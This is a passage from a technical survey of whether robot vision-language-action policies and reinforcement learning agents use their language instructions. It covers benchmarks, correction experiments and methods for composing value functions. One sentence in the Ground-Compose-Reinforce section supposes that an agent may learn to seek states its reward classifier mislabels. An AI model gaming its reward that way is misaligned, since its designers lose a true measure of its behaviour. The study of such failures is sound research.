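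More varied recordings don't necessarily remove the shortcut. On two large collections of real robot data, the image-only model in *LangForce* reached a training error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the model that also received text. The image-only model failed almost every task in SIMPLER, a simulator whose images look different from the recordings. A policy can therefore reach a low training error by relying on details of the training images.

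### A different task in a familiar scene

Replacing an instruction is a better test than deleting it, because deleting it leaves the robot without a clear goal. Fang and colleagues built a benchmark called LIBERO-CF by writing 50 new tasks for LIBERO's scenes. For example, a robot that has learned to pick up one object in a scene might receive an instruction about another. The researchers counted how often the robot completed the new task and how often it completed the old one instead.

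| Success after the instruction changed (%) | New task | Old task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

Some of the new tasks involve objects that the robots never saw during fine-tuning, so a lack of skill explains part of the low success rate, but not why the robots so often completed the old task. The robots also touched the newly named object more often than they completed the task with it. With π0.5, they touched it in 30.8% of runs.

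To test whether the old object was distracting the robots, the researchers removed it from 15 of the tasks and kept the new instructions. Average success rose from 20% to 40%. Some of this gain may have come from having a less cluttered scene, but together with the robots' frequent return to the old task, it is good evidence that familiar objects were drawing them away from the instructions.

Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, asked which parts of an instruction a robot misses. They tested π0.5 on LIBERO's 40 original tasks and on 59 new ones in the same layouts. Success fell from 93.8% on the original tasks to 21.4% on the new ones. It was 29.3% when the new instruction named a different object to pick up, and 11% when it described the other of two identical bowls. When only the destination changed, for example from the plate to the stove, the robot failed all 260 attempts.

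In *InstructMove*, π0.5 reached a newly named object almost as often as the original one, so these failures aren't a fixed property of the model. Fine-tuning on a benchmark may contribute to them. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes how a VLA can improve its benchmark score by learning the repeated layouts, while becoming less sensitive to instructions.

Average success over separate instructions can hide that a robot ignores them. A car that always turns left will succeed on half of an equal mix of "turn left" and "turn right" instructions. *Language2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for driving VLAs, therefore pairs two instructions in the same scene and checks whether the car carries out both. Most failures were one-sided, with the car repeating the same behaviour whichever instruction it received. *LA4VLA* does the reverse, keeping an instruction such as "transport the object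 horizontally to the left" and changing the image. If the planned direction changes, the robot is probably taking it from the image.

Robots can also react to edits that shouldn't matter. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a robot policy called VLA-Adapter succeeded in only 46.8% of episodes with reworded instructions. Success rose to 70.9% when a separate text model, T5, processed the instruction and the policy's own language model always received the sentence "perform the task" instead. Adding T5 while still giving the instruction to the policy's language model raised success only to 47.3%, so the policy had probably overfitted to particular wordings received through that model.

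### Making the text count for more

Fang and colleagues strengthened the effect of the text without retraining the VLA. Their method, counterfactual action guidance, calculates one movement with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

guided movement = movement without text + ω × (movement with text − movement without text)

Suppose the robot would move its gripper 4 cm to the left without text and 2 cm to the left with the instruction, so the text shifts the movement 2 cm to the right. The method multiplies this shift by ω. With ω = 1 the gripper still moves 2 cm to the left, with ω = 1.5 it moves 1 cm to the left, and with ω = 3 it moves 2 cm to the right. If the text shifted the movement in the wrong direction, an ω above 1 would amplify that shift too.

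The better version of guidance uses a separate model, trained only on images, to supply the movement without text. It raised π0.5's success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and reduced how often it completed the old tasks instead from 60.9% to 36.2%. The reduction was much larger than the gain because guidance can weaken the robot's habit of doing the old task but can't teach it a skill it lacks.

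A few demonstrations of the other tasks helped a great deal on a real robot arm. The researchers gave π0.5 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and up to two of each alternative. Across four alternative tasks, with ten attempts at each, the totals were:

| Demonstrations of each alternative | Successes in 40, π0.5 alone | Successes in 40, with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
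| 2 | 22 | 30 |

Hou and Zhao had less success when they trained on many tasks. Fine-tuning on a single new task raised success on it from 3.75% (0% in the paper's abstract) to 90%, but a robot with only one task can do it without using the instruction. Fine-tuning on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the new tasks from 0% to 28%. When the training set included all 40 original tasks, success on the new tasks reached only 4%.

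They call this dilution. Both runs lasted 200,000 steps, so the new tasks also got a much smaller share of the practice in the larger run. The result doesn't show that a VLA can't learn so many instructions. But there was little sign that language use had improved in general. Across all 59 changed tasks, most of them absent from training, the two largest runs scored 22.8% and 20.4%, against 21.4% for the original model.

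*CAST* (2025) adds counterfactual labels to existing recordings, pairing a recorded scene with other instructions and the actions that fit them. A navigation robot trained with these labels did 27% better than one trained on the standard labels. The latter could still "move between the rows of chairs", which required little more than avoiding collisions, but it struggled to find a named object.

*LangForce* changes the training objective and leaves the data alone. It adds a bonus of

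log p(l | a, s) − log p(l | s)

which is high when the robot's action makes the instruction easier to guess than the scene alone does. If the scene gives the instruction a probability of 0.5 and the scene and action together give it 0.9, the bonus is 0.85 bits. If the scene already determines the instruction, no action can earn a bonus, so the recordings need at least some ambiguity for this to work.

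The new objective and a change to the network together raised success in SIMPLER from 55.2% to 66.5%. The network change alone raised it to 57.5%. On a real robot arm that had learned to pick up four vegetables in the same scene, successes rose from 71 to 97 out of 120 attempts. These scores count completed tasks, so they don't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right object and how much from handling objects better.

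### Correcting how a robot moves

All these edits change the task. "Grasp the carrot by its green end" changes only how the robot does the task, which makes it the closest robot counterpart to an item on a strategy list. Park and colleagues tested whether robots use such instructions to recover from failures.

The researchers tested five vision-language-action models (VLAs) on four pick-and-place tasks in SIMPLER. Three were general models (π0, InternVLA-M1 and QwenGR00T), and the other two, InstructVLA and LangForce, came from projects that aimed to improve instruction-following. Whenever a robot failed, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the video to write a correction of one or two sentences. The researchers checked 50 of these corrections by hand and found that 44 identified the cause of the failure and all 50 could be carried out.

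They then reran each failure from the same starting position in three ways:

- A retry kept the original instruction but used a new random seed.
- A correction added the advice to the instruction and kept the old seed.
- An inverted correction added the opposite advice and kept the old seed.

One correction was to move the gripper further right and line it up with the spoon's handle before closing. The inverted version was to move the gripper further left and line it up with the spoon's bowl after opening. A robot that uses advice well should recover most often with the original correction and least often with the inverted one.

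| Failures recovered (%) | Three general VLAs | Two instruction-following VLAs |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | 28.2 | 11.2 |
| Correction | 12.8 | 6.8 |
| Inverted correction | 11.8 | 3.4 |

Performance was worse with corrections than without them, and none of the five models showed a statistically significant difference between corrections and inverted corrections.

The comparison with retries isn't quite fair, because a retry uses new random numbers while a correction reuses the ones that led to the failure. Park and colleagues therefore repeated the corrections with the same new seed as the retries. Across all five models, retries recovered 20.9% of failures, corrections 10.8% and inverted corrections 10.5%. Even when only the text differed, adding advice still roughly halved the recovery rate, and whether the advice was right made little difference.

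To test whether any extra sentence would confuse the robots, the researchers added a neutral one of similar length that encouraged the robot to follow its instruction and succeed. With the old seed, the neutral sentence recovered 19.7% of failures, against 10.2% for corrections. The harm therefore came from the content of the corrections, even though the robots didn't use that content as intended.

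Advice during the task was no more useful. A smaller vision-and-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, monitored the robot and could give advice every eight steps. When it gave advice only after detecting a problem, the success rate barely changed. When it described the next movement every time, the success rate fell from 69.4% to 56.5% for the general models and from 62.8% to 45.8% for the other two. Some of this advice may have been wrong, so the controlled reruns are stronger evidence about how the robots use text.

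### Changing only the training text

Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was the standard practice of giving each recorded episode a single instruction, which names only the task.

To test this, the researchers added text to BridgeData V2, a large set of robot demonstrations. GPT-5.4-mini turned existing annotations of the robot's movements at each moment into 272,662 short instructions for parts of 43,771 episodes, telling the robot, for example, to move down over a spoon until its gripper was at the right height. The researchers then trained new versions of all five models on the demonstrations with the added instructions, and control versions on the same demonstrations with only the original instructions.

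They also used a more direct measure than task success. For each failure, they compared the gripper's path under the correction with its path under the inverted correction. If the correction was to move right, the first path should lie further right. A robot that ignored the text would pass this test about half the time by chance.

| | Control models | Enriched models |
|---|---|---|
| Moved in the stated direction | 52.7% | 84.4% |
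| Median difference in that direction | 0.15 cm | 1.74 cm |
| Failures recovered by a retry | 13.1% | 14.4% |
| Failures recovered by a correction | 5.9% | 12.1% |
| Failures recovered by an inverted correction | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Change in success with constant advice | −13.1 points | −2.0 points |

The original public models moved in the stated direction 53.5% of the time, so ordinary retraining made no difference. All five enriched models scored between 77.7% and 89.3%. The demonstrations stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the training text was a cause of the original failure. It doesn't show which feature of the new text mattered, because the sentences both changed during an episode and described movements, and no experiment tested these features separately.

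### Why better steering did not bring more success

The enriched models responded to directions far more reliably, but corrections still recovered slightly fewer failures than retries did. Corrections outperformed inverted corrections by 2.1 percentage points in the control models and 2.5 in the enriched ones. The new training seems to have made extra text less harmful without making correct advice much more useful.

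This is partly because moving in the right direction may not be enough. If a gripper is 3 cm too far left, moving it 1.7 cm to the right follows the advice but may still miss the spoon. The measure also covers only left, right, up and down, so a robot could pass while ignoring advice about which part of the object to hold or when to close its gripper.

Timing doesn't seem to be the problem, although the robot received each correction before it started and had to apply it later. Park and colleagues looked separately at failures that began at the first step, where the advice came at the right moment, and corrections were no better there.

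The researchers think success on these tasks depends largely on the scene and on chance. Many failures disappear on a second attempt, and an inverted correction can succeed simply by making the robot do something different. The retries make the role of chance clear, but the role of the scene is less certain because the image-only model in *LangForce* failed almost all of these SIMPLER tasks. The robots may need the text to identify the task even if they gain little from advice about how to do it.

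### Tasks that depend on the instruction

Park and colleagues then built a benchmark, SIMPLER-IN, in which essential information appears only in the text. In one task, an invisible barrier blocks one side of a carrot, and the instruction tells the robot which side is open. In another, the robot has to grasp the carrot by its green or orange end. In the third, it has to put a spoon on the near or far half of a towel. A scripted controller completed all three, so they are physically possible.

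In the barrier task, the robots sometimes put the carrot on the plate, but always by passing over the barrier. For the other two tasks, the researchers measured the share of successful attempts that also followed the how-level instruction, which would be 50% by guessing.

| Successful attempts that followed the instruction (%) | Carrot end | Towel half |
|---|---|---|
| Public models | 54.5 | 52.5 |
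| Control models | 46.7 | 46.4 |
| Enriched models | 35.3 | 44.4 |

The enriched models did no better than guessing, although they had learned to follow directions such as "left" and "down". This is because few of the sentences added to their training text described parts of objects. About 83.5% mentioned a direction of movement, but only 0.24% mentioned the near or far part of something, and only 0.004%, or about 11 sentences, identified part of an object by its colour. The models had learned to follow the kinds of advice common in their training data, not how-level instructions in general.

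An agent given a list of strategies may respond correctly when "keep left" becomes "keep right" but still ignore "stay behind the barrier", so the experimenter has to test each kind of item separately. These results come from one simulated robot arm, one dataset and short tasks, with 24 attempts per task for each model, so they are weak evidence of how other robots would perform.

### Changing the task halfway through

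People often change their minds after a robot has started a task. Chen and colleagues tested three VLAs on the ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal. These tasks share a scene, so the robot has to use its instruction at the start to tell which one to do. All three VLAs succeeded more than 90% of the time when the instruction stayed the same. The researchers then interrupted each task at many points, switched to each of the other nine instructions, and recorded how often the robot completed the new task.

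| | Average success after a switch |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.252 |
| MolmoAct | 0.295 |
| π0.5 | 0.403 |

The starting scene doesn't identify the task, but once the robot is holding the wine bottle, the image rules out most of the other tasks. In an experiment on a different set of ten tasks, Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the task from the network's internal representation of the image, with 95.8% overall accuracy. In a separate test of two instructions in one scene, the classifier couldn't tell them apart before the robot had touched anything, but it could afterwards. The visual shortcut can therefore appear partway through a task, even when the robot needed the text to begin. An and Ha found that information inside a network doesn't necessarily control its actions, but the robots' behaviour is consistent with their using this shortcut. For example, π0.5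 carried on putting a bowl on the stove after the instruction had changed to one about a wine bottle.

Chen and colleagues formalise this with steerable states. A state is steerable from task A to task B if the robot could complete A from there and can also complete B with high probability after the instruction changes. Their coverage ratio for a pair of tasks is

(states where the robot can switch in both directions) ÷ (states where it can complete at least one task)

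If the robot can complete at least one of the two tasks from 200 states, and can switch either way in 50 of them, the ratio is 0.25.

A low ratio could mean that the robot ignores its text, but it could also mean that the robot never learned to put down a bottle and fetch a bowl. In the paper's formulas, the chance of completing B after a switch is the same as the chance of completing B when the robot starts from the state where the switch happened. For a policy without memory, the ratio therefore measures how many states allow the robot to do both tasks. Counting how often the robot continues with the old task, as Fang and colleagues did, would help to distinguish the two problems.

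Measuring the ratio also takes thousands of runs, so the researchers instead look for states with low conditional mutual information, where the action depends little on the instruction. If a successful switch must shift at least a share ε of the action probability, the mutual information must be at least ε² ÷ 2. With ε = 0.4, that is 0.08 in natural units, or about 0.12 bits. A state below this limit can't be steerable, and a state above it might not be either. Across several models, the measure correlated with success after a switch at 0.74.

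### Adding examples of switching

Ordinary demonstrations rarely show a robot abandoning one task for another. ReSteer, the training method that Chen and colleagues propose, creates such examples:

1. It chooses a state partway through task A where the instruction has little effect on the robot's actions.
2. It finds a nearby state in a demonstration of task B at the same stage, such as before the grasp or while carrying an object.
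3. It generates a movement between the two and continues with task B under B's instruction.
4. After training on these examples, the robot attempts more switches, and the system trains it again on the ones that succeed.

The data now contain different actions for different instructions in the same state. In simulation, the generated examples raised π0.5's average success after a switch by 8.8 percentage points, and the full method raised it by 11 points. A version trained on only five pairs of tasks gained 3.9 points on those pairs and 3.7 on the others, so what the robot learned carried over to switches it had not been trained on.

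On a real robot arm in a small kitchen, π0.5 fine-tuned on ordinary demonstrations succeeded in 90% of trials on single tasks but only 33% after the instruction was switched. With ReSteer, it succeeded in 85% on single tasks and 73% after a switch. The paper's results for five individual switches average 40% with ordinary fine-tuning and 93% with ReSteer, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, although both comparisons favour ReSteer. The largest gains were 80 percentage points. In one of these cases, the instruction changed before the robot had grasped anything, from putting a tea bag in a drawer to putting a bowl on a shelf, and success rose from 20% to 100%.

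ReSteer adds new movements as well as new pairings of text and action, so the robot may have improved because it relies more on its instruction, because it learned to move from one task to another, or for both reasons. The enriched-text experiment gives clearer evidence about language because it kept the same demonstrations.

### What should carry over to reward training

Agents trained with rewards, like those trained by imitation, can ignore the instruction and infer the task from the scene if each scene always comes with one task. Giving reward-trained agents different instructions in the same state should help them too, provided the reward depends on the instruction.

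Training by reward may improve how robots deal with unfamiliar instructions. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compared VLAs fine-tuned by PPO with VLAs fine-tuned on demonstrations, using pick-and-place tasks. The PPO versions generalised better to new language and new conditions for carrying out the task, and about equally well to new images. But success on unfamiliar tasks doesn't directly measure how behaviour changes when someone edits the instruction.

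For how-level instructions, changing the training method may not help by itself. A reward for putting a carrot on a plate is the same whichever end the robot holds it by, so it doesn't teach the robot what "green end" means. *CounterAlign* (2026) makes a similar point about learned rewards that measure only task success, and trains a reward model to judge whether the actions match the instruction. For a strategy list, the reward would have to check each item as well as the final result.

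The trouble with switching halfway through a task seems less likely to carry over to reinforcement learning agents. They learn by trial and error, so they visit many states that a skilled demonstrator would avoid and get more practice at recovering from awkward positions. The agent in *Horizon*, for example, coped well when requests changed during a fight. Its requests were numbers, which are easier to interpret than sentences, but its training also included relabelled steps. Like ReSteer's added examples, these taught the agent that the right action in a given state depends on the request.

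## Reinforcement learning agents tested on new combinations of instructions

Robots trained by imitation often carry on with a familiar task when told to do a different one. An agent trained by reward gets less reward when it does this, as long as the reward depends on the instruction. But it can practise only the instructions in its training set, which can't include every combination.

Suppose an agent has trained on "pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red box". The instruction "pick up a blue box" tests compositional generalisation because it combines familiar parts in a new way. "Grab the blue key" rewords a familiar task and "pick up a blue lamp" names a new object, so neither tests compositional generalisation. Some studies still average results over all three kinds of instruction.

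### Sentences and codes without parts

In an early experiment, *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary sentences, used as instructions, with codes that carry the same information. The agent pushes coloured objects around a simulated scene. Each instruction describes an arrangement, such as a red ball in front of a blue cube, and the agent earns a reward when a push makes the description true.

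Such rewards are rare at first, so the system also relabels attempts with instructions they happened to satisfy. If the agent fails to move the red ball but leaves a green one behind the cube, the system stores that push again as a success for an instruction about the green ball. The agent did much worse without this relabelling, which resembles the method in *Horizon*.

One version of the agent read the sentences word by word. Another received a code for each sentence. The network that made the codes could reconstruct every sentence perfectly from them, but the codes didn't have separate parts for "red" and "ball".

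Jiang and colleagues split 600 instructions into training and test sets in two ways. The first split was random, with 70% of the instructions used for training. In the second, no training instruction had "red" in its first half, but every test instruction did.

| Instructions completed per episode | Sentences | Codes | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split, training | 21.50 | 6.26 | 0.17 |
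| Random split, test | 21.49 | 5.78 | 0.21 |
| "Red" split, training | 20.09 | 7.54 | 0.11 |
| "Red" split, test | 8.13 | 0.76 | 0.18 |

As with SCAN, the random split was easy. On the "red" split, where a familiar word moved to a new position, the agent with sentences kept 40% of its training performance and the agent with codes kept 10%. These percentages give a fairer comparison than the raw scores because the agent with codes had learned much less during training. Word structure clearly helped, but it didn't prevent a large drop in performance.

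Two other comparisons help explain why sentences worked. An agent given an arbitrary label for each instruction did as well as the sentence agent when there were few instructions, but got worse as the number grew. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern with their numbered goals. An agent given the words without their order couldn't tell which object should go in front of which. It learned quickly at first, then levelled off at about eight instructions per episode.

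The sentence agent also worked as the lower level of a two-level system, in which a second policy chose a new instruction every five steps. Together they solved all three of the main arrangement tasks, while an ordinary reinforcement learning agent solved two. The sentence agent must therefore have responded to changes of instruction during an episode.

### Text about how the world behaves

A strategy list can contain facts as well as commands, for example that red tiles are traps. *BabyAI++* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether agents could use new combinations of such facts. It added coloured floor tiles to BabyAI's grid worlds. Some tiles are traps that end the episode without a reward, some swap forward and backward movement, and others are sticky or slippery. The effect of each colour changes from episode to episode, and the agent receives a text that explains it.

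Some pairs of colour and effect never occurred in training, but the test could use any pair, new or familiar. Cao and colleagues compared an agent without text and three agents that received the text in different ways, over 1,000 episodes each.

| Success in training → test (%) | Go to the red ball | Put one object next to another |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 95.8 → 93.7 | 46.1 → 52.1 |
| Text joined to the image features | 96.4 → 92.3 | 42.7 → 45.9 |
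| Text rescales the image features (FiLM) | 98.6 → 85.5 | 51.8 → 50.8 |
| Network matches sentences to tiles (attention) | 97.5 → 94.2 | 65.4 → 68.3 |

The agent without text has no information about what a colour means in a particular episode, yet it reached the red ball in 93.7% of test episodes. Most episodes evidently didn't require the text, perhaps because the agent could walk around the coloured tiles. The attention agent's lead of half a percentage point could easily be chance.

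On that task, FiLM scored best in training and worst in testing, below the agent that received no text. Cao and colleagues suspect that it memorised whole sentences without learning what the individual words meant. FiLM probably did even worse on new pairs than the table shows, because the test also included familiar ones. If half the test episodes contained only familiar pairs and FiLM still succeeded in 98.6% of those, it would have succeeded in 72.4% of the rest.

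In the harder task, the attention agent beat the agent without text by 16.2 points in testing, but it was 19.3 points ahead in training. The agent without text also scored higher in testing than in training, so the test episodes may have been slightly easier. These results are better evidence that matching sentences to tiles helps an agent learn than that it helps the agent generalise to new combinations.

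### Combining learned values with "and", "or" and "not"

The agents described so far had to learn that text has parts, but CERLLA ("compositionally-enabled reinforcement learning language agent") has built-in rules for combining them. In *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2025) tested it in a version of BabyAI where the agent has to pick up an object that fits a description.

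There are three kinds of object (key, ball and box) and six colours, which makes 18 different objects. An instruction can mention one property or its opposite, such as "a box" or "an object that is not a box", which gives 18 instructions for the nine properties. It can also join a colour and a kind of object with "and" or "or", with or without "not" before each. That gives eight instructions for each of the 18 pairs, or 144, which brings the total to 162.

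CERLLA translates the sentence into a logical formula, then uses the formula to combine values it has already learned. This method of combining values comes from *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020). Its value function, Q(s, g, a), adds a goal, *g*, to the state and action used in an ordinary value function, Q(s, a). Here, *g* is the object the agent intends to pick up. During training, the agent gets a very large penalty if it ends the episode with any other object, so it learns a separate set of values for each *g*.

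If A and B are two tasks, such as "pick up something blue" and "pick up a box", the rules are:

- A or B: max(Q_A, Q_B)
- A and B: min(Q_A, Q_B)
- not A: Q_all + Q_none − Q_A

Q_all is the value function for a task in which every object earns the full reward, and Q_none is for a task in which no object does. After combining the values, the agent takes the action with the highest value for any object.

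For example, suppose an agent is told to "pick up a blue object that is not a box". Each step, including the final pick-up, gives a reward of −0.1, and picking up the right object adds 2. The blue box is three steps away, so heading straight for it has a value of 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 in tasks where it is the right object and −0.3 in tasks where it isn't. The table shows this value for each object.

| Object | Steps | Blue | Box | Not box | Blue and not box |
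|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue box | 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Red ball | 4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Red box | 5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Blue key | 6 | 1.4 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

For the blue key, "not box" is 1.4 + (−0.6) − (−0.6) = 1.4. The last column shows the smaller of the "blue" and "not box" values. Only the key has a positive value there, so the agent goes to the key even though it is the furthest away.

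The agent compares actions. Suppose the key is to the left, the other objects are to the right, and a step in the wrong direction adds two steps to the route.

| Blue and not box | Step left | Step right |
|---|---|---|
| Blue box | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Red ball | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Red box | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Blue key | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Highest value | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The agent steps left. With ordinary value functions, it would go the wrong way, because they store only the value of the best object for each action. For "blue", a step right is worth 1.7 because of the blue box, and a step left 1.5. For "not box", a step right is worth 1.6 because of the red ball, and a step left 1.4. Taking the smaller of the two values for each step gives 1.6 for right and 1.4 for left, so the agent would step right, where no object is both blue and not a box.

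### From a sentence to a formula

CERLLA needs 19 million steps of training before it receives any instructions. It learns Q_none in one million steps and Q_all in 18 million, one million for each object. It then builds a value function for each of the nine properties by taking the "wanted" values for objects with that property and the "unwanted" values for the rest. With these functions, the agent picked up an object with the right property 98% of the time.

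A language model, GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, translates the sentences. The nine value functions have names like "Symbol_3", and nobody tells the model which one means "blue". It has to find out by trial and error:

1. The model receives the new sentence and up to ten earlier sentences with formulas that worked, chosen for their similarity to the new one.
2. It proposes ten formulas, such as "Symbol_3 and not Symbol_7".
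3. The system combines the value functions according to each formula and runs the resulting policy for 100 episodes.
4. If a formula succeeds in at least 92% of them, the system saves it as an example for later sentences. If it already has a formula for the same sentence, it keeps the shorter one.

The language model's weights never change. Cohen and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning because success in the environment determines which examples the model gets, but it is closer to the systems that use reward to select a text.

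When all 162 instructions were available for training, CERLLA with GPT-4 reached 92% success within 600,000 steps, or 19.6 million including the earlier practice. An agent given the correct formula for every sentence also scored 92%, so translation errors no longer limited CERLLA's success rate. The comparison agents used the original BabyAI design, in which one network receives the image and the sentence and learns from rewards. They reached about 80% after 21 million steps, although they had instructions from the start.

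Cohen and colleagues then trained the agents on 81 randomly chosen instructions and tested them on the other 81. CERLLA did about equally well on both sets. The single network, which also used a pretrained model to process the instructions, did much worse on the new instructions than on the familiar ones, even after 21 million steps.

This split was fairly lenient. For any colour and kind of object, such as blue and box, the chance that all eight sentences combining them ended up in the test set is about 0.3%. So CERLLA had almost certainly trained on at least one sentence combining "blue" and "box", and the test mostly measured whether it could handle "and", "or" and "not" in new arrangements. A harder test would leave out every sentence that combines "blue" with "box", or every use of "not" with "blue".

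The agent had also practised picking up all 18 objects before it saw any instructions, so a new instruction only changed which objects it should accept and never required a new movement. This is a sensible way to build an agent, but although the held-out test reveals much about how well CERLLA translates new instructions, it provides little evidence about whether its movement skills generalise.

CERLLA's performance depended heavily on the language model. With GPT-3.5, it did no better than the single network after two million steps of training with instructions. It found working formulas for most of the tasks, but many were needlessly complicated. For "an object that is not grey", it had saved "(Symbol_0 and Symbol_1) or not Symbol_4", where "not Symbol_4" would have been enough. Examples like this probably made it harder to work out what each symbol meant. Both language models are now old,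 and current ones could probably do these translations easily.

The main comparison changes two things at once, because CERLLA has both a language model to translate its sentences and value functions that it can combine. In the project's forerunner, *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Compositional Policies*, Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2021) tested versions of their agent with parts removed and attributed its fast generalisation to having both components.

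### When the combination is exact

Nangue Tasse and colleagues proved that their rules give the best possible policy for every combination under certain conditions:

- All tasks have the same states and actions, and actions have the same effects in each task.
- Taking an action in a given state always has the same result.
- All tasks end at the same set of goals, and their rewards differ only at those goals.

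The full algebra, in which "blue or not blue" accepts everything, for example, also requires each goal to have one of only two possible rewards. The proof applies to exact value functions, but a neural network only approximates them.

The condition on rewards is the most important one for strategy lists. "Pick up a box" meets it because the instruction depends on how the episode ends. "Keep two tiles away from the balls" does not, because it changes the reward along the way, so the same route to the same box would have different values under different lists. CERLLA's formulas can therefore represent what-level instructions about objects, but not most how-level ones.

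Skill Machines extends the same approach by adding sequences and constraints. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) tested it on tasks such as delivering coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The state includes a record of which constraints the agent has broken. Keeping two tiles away from the balls could be such a constraint, but someone would have to define it before training.

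Random results cause a different problem, which Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof show with a counterexample. Suppose there are two goals, X and Y, and reaching a wanted goal earns a reward of 1.

| Action | Where it leads | Cost | Return if only X is wanted | Return if either is wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Always Y | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | X or Y with equal probability | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.875 |

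If either goal is acceptable, the best choice is action 3, the gamble that loses little reward. But an agent learning to reach one specific goal gets a large penalty whenever action 3 leads to the other. Action 3 therefore has a low value for both goals, and taking the maximum of the two values never selects it. With ten goals, the same construction has 1,023 possible sets of acceptable goals, each with a different best action.

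How much this matters in practice depends on the task. Nangue Tasse and colleagues relaxed their conditions in a four-room world with 16 possible tasks. They added rewards along the way, let tasks end at different goals, and made the agent sometimes slip in the wrong direction. Most of the combined policies were still optimal or very close to it. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof used up to 16 rooms and retrained the value functions at each slip rate. Their combined policies stayed close to the best possible return when slips were rare, but fell further below it as the slip rate rose to 50%.

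They also proved that, without randomness, two value functions are enough for every combination. In the table for "blue and not box", for example, each entry is either the object's value when it is wanted or its value when it isn't, so the agent can skip the arithmetic and work out which objects fit the description. CERLLA's training uses this shortcut to build its nine value functions. In the room experiments with frequent slips, selecting values this way worked better than repeated arithmetic, probably because each operation on approximate values can add to the error. The advantage disappeared in a video game where a neural network estimated the values.

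### Combining the parts of a reward

Ground-Compose-Reinforce, published in July 2025, puts the composition in the reward. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, wanted agents that could learn a new task without anyone programming a reward for it. The method has three stages:

1. Ground: a classifier learns from labelled recordings to recognise basic properties, such as whether the agent is at something red or at a triangle.
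2. Compose: a person writes the task in a formal language that combines these properties.
3. Reinforce: the agent practises the task and uses the classifier to calculate its own rewards.

The formal language is the reward machine, a diagram of stages with conditions for moving between them. One example is to reach a red triangle, then something green, then something blue that isn't a triangle. The machine tracks which stage the agent has reached, so it can represent sequences, which CERLLA's formulas can't. It gives a reward of 1 at the end.

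The agent still has to practise each new task, because the method combines definitions of success, not skills. To speed up practice when rewards are rare, Li and colleagues also learn a small set of value functions from the recordings and combine them to estimate the value of each state for the new task.

The classifier is the weak point. If it judged "blue" and "triangle" each correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would get both right only about 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning could make this worse, since an agent may learn to seek out the states that the classifier mislabels.

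Li and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with images and in a robot simulator, and scored the agents with the true definition of each task. The agents learned behaviours that never appeared in the labelled recordings, while methods that learned from whole task descriptions failed. This is good evidence for learning the parts separately when labelled data is scarce. However, the agents receive formal specifications, so the experiments don't test whether they could interpret a sentence.

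### Built-in and learned composition

The three approaches need different things from the people who build them.

| | CERLLA | Ground-Compose-Reinforce | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it learns | How to reach each goal, and which symbols fit which words | How to recognise each property, then each task | The whole route from text to action |
| What people provide | A set of goals and a test of success | Labelled recordings and a formal task description | Instructions and a reward for each |
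| What a new combination needs | A correct formula | More practice | Nothing extra |
| Likely cause of failure | A wrong formula, or an instruction no formula can represent | Classifier errors | Misreading an unfamiliar sentence |

The single network is the most flexible, because it can in principle learn any instruction that has a reward, but it is the least reliable on new combinations in these experiments. It also needs a lot of data. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) measured how much training its agents needed and found strong evidence that the deep learning methods of the time needed too much training to learn compositional language.

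Cohen and colleagues compared the two approaches on instructions made entirely from "and", "or" and "not". This is the most favourable case for CERLLA, because its built-in rules fit them well. The results would probably be quite different for instructions such as "put the box near the door, but not too near".

CERLLA's composition was only partly built in, because it relied on GPT-4 to understand new sentences, an ability GPT-4 had learned from large amounts of text without any built-in rules of logic. CERLLA's results support giving an agent explicit rules for combining skills, but they don't show that a network can't learn to combine words from data. The single networks may have had too little language to learn from.

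### Does reward training itself help?

Every comparison so far has been between agents trained by reward. To find out whether the reward itself helps agents follow new combinations of instructions, researchers have to train the same model in different ways.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) did this with two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The four tasks turn one sequence of words or symbols into another, with no environment to act in. One is SCAN, and the other three turn sentences into formal representations of their meaning or database queries. Test examples combine familiar parts in new ways or are longer than any in training.

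Supervised training teaches the model to predict each word of the correct answer. For reward training, Fu and Liu used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples eight complete answers and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation

If two of the eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. This is why reward training from scratch was unstable, and why Fu and Liu began with supervised training.

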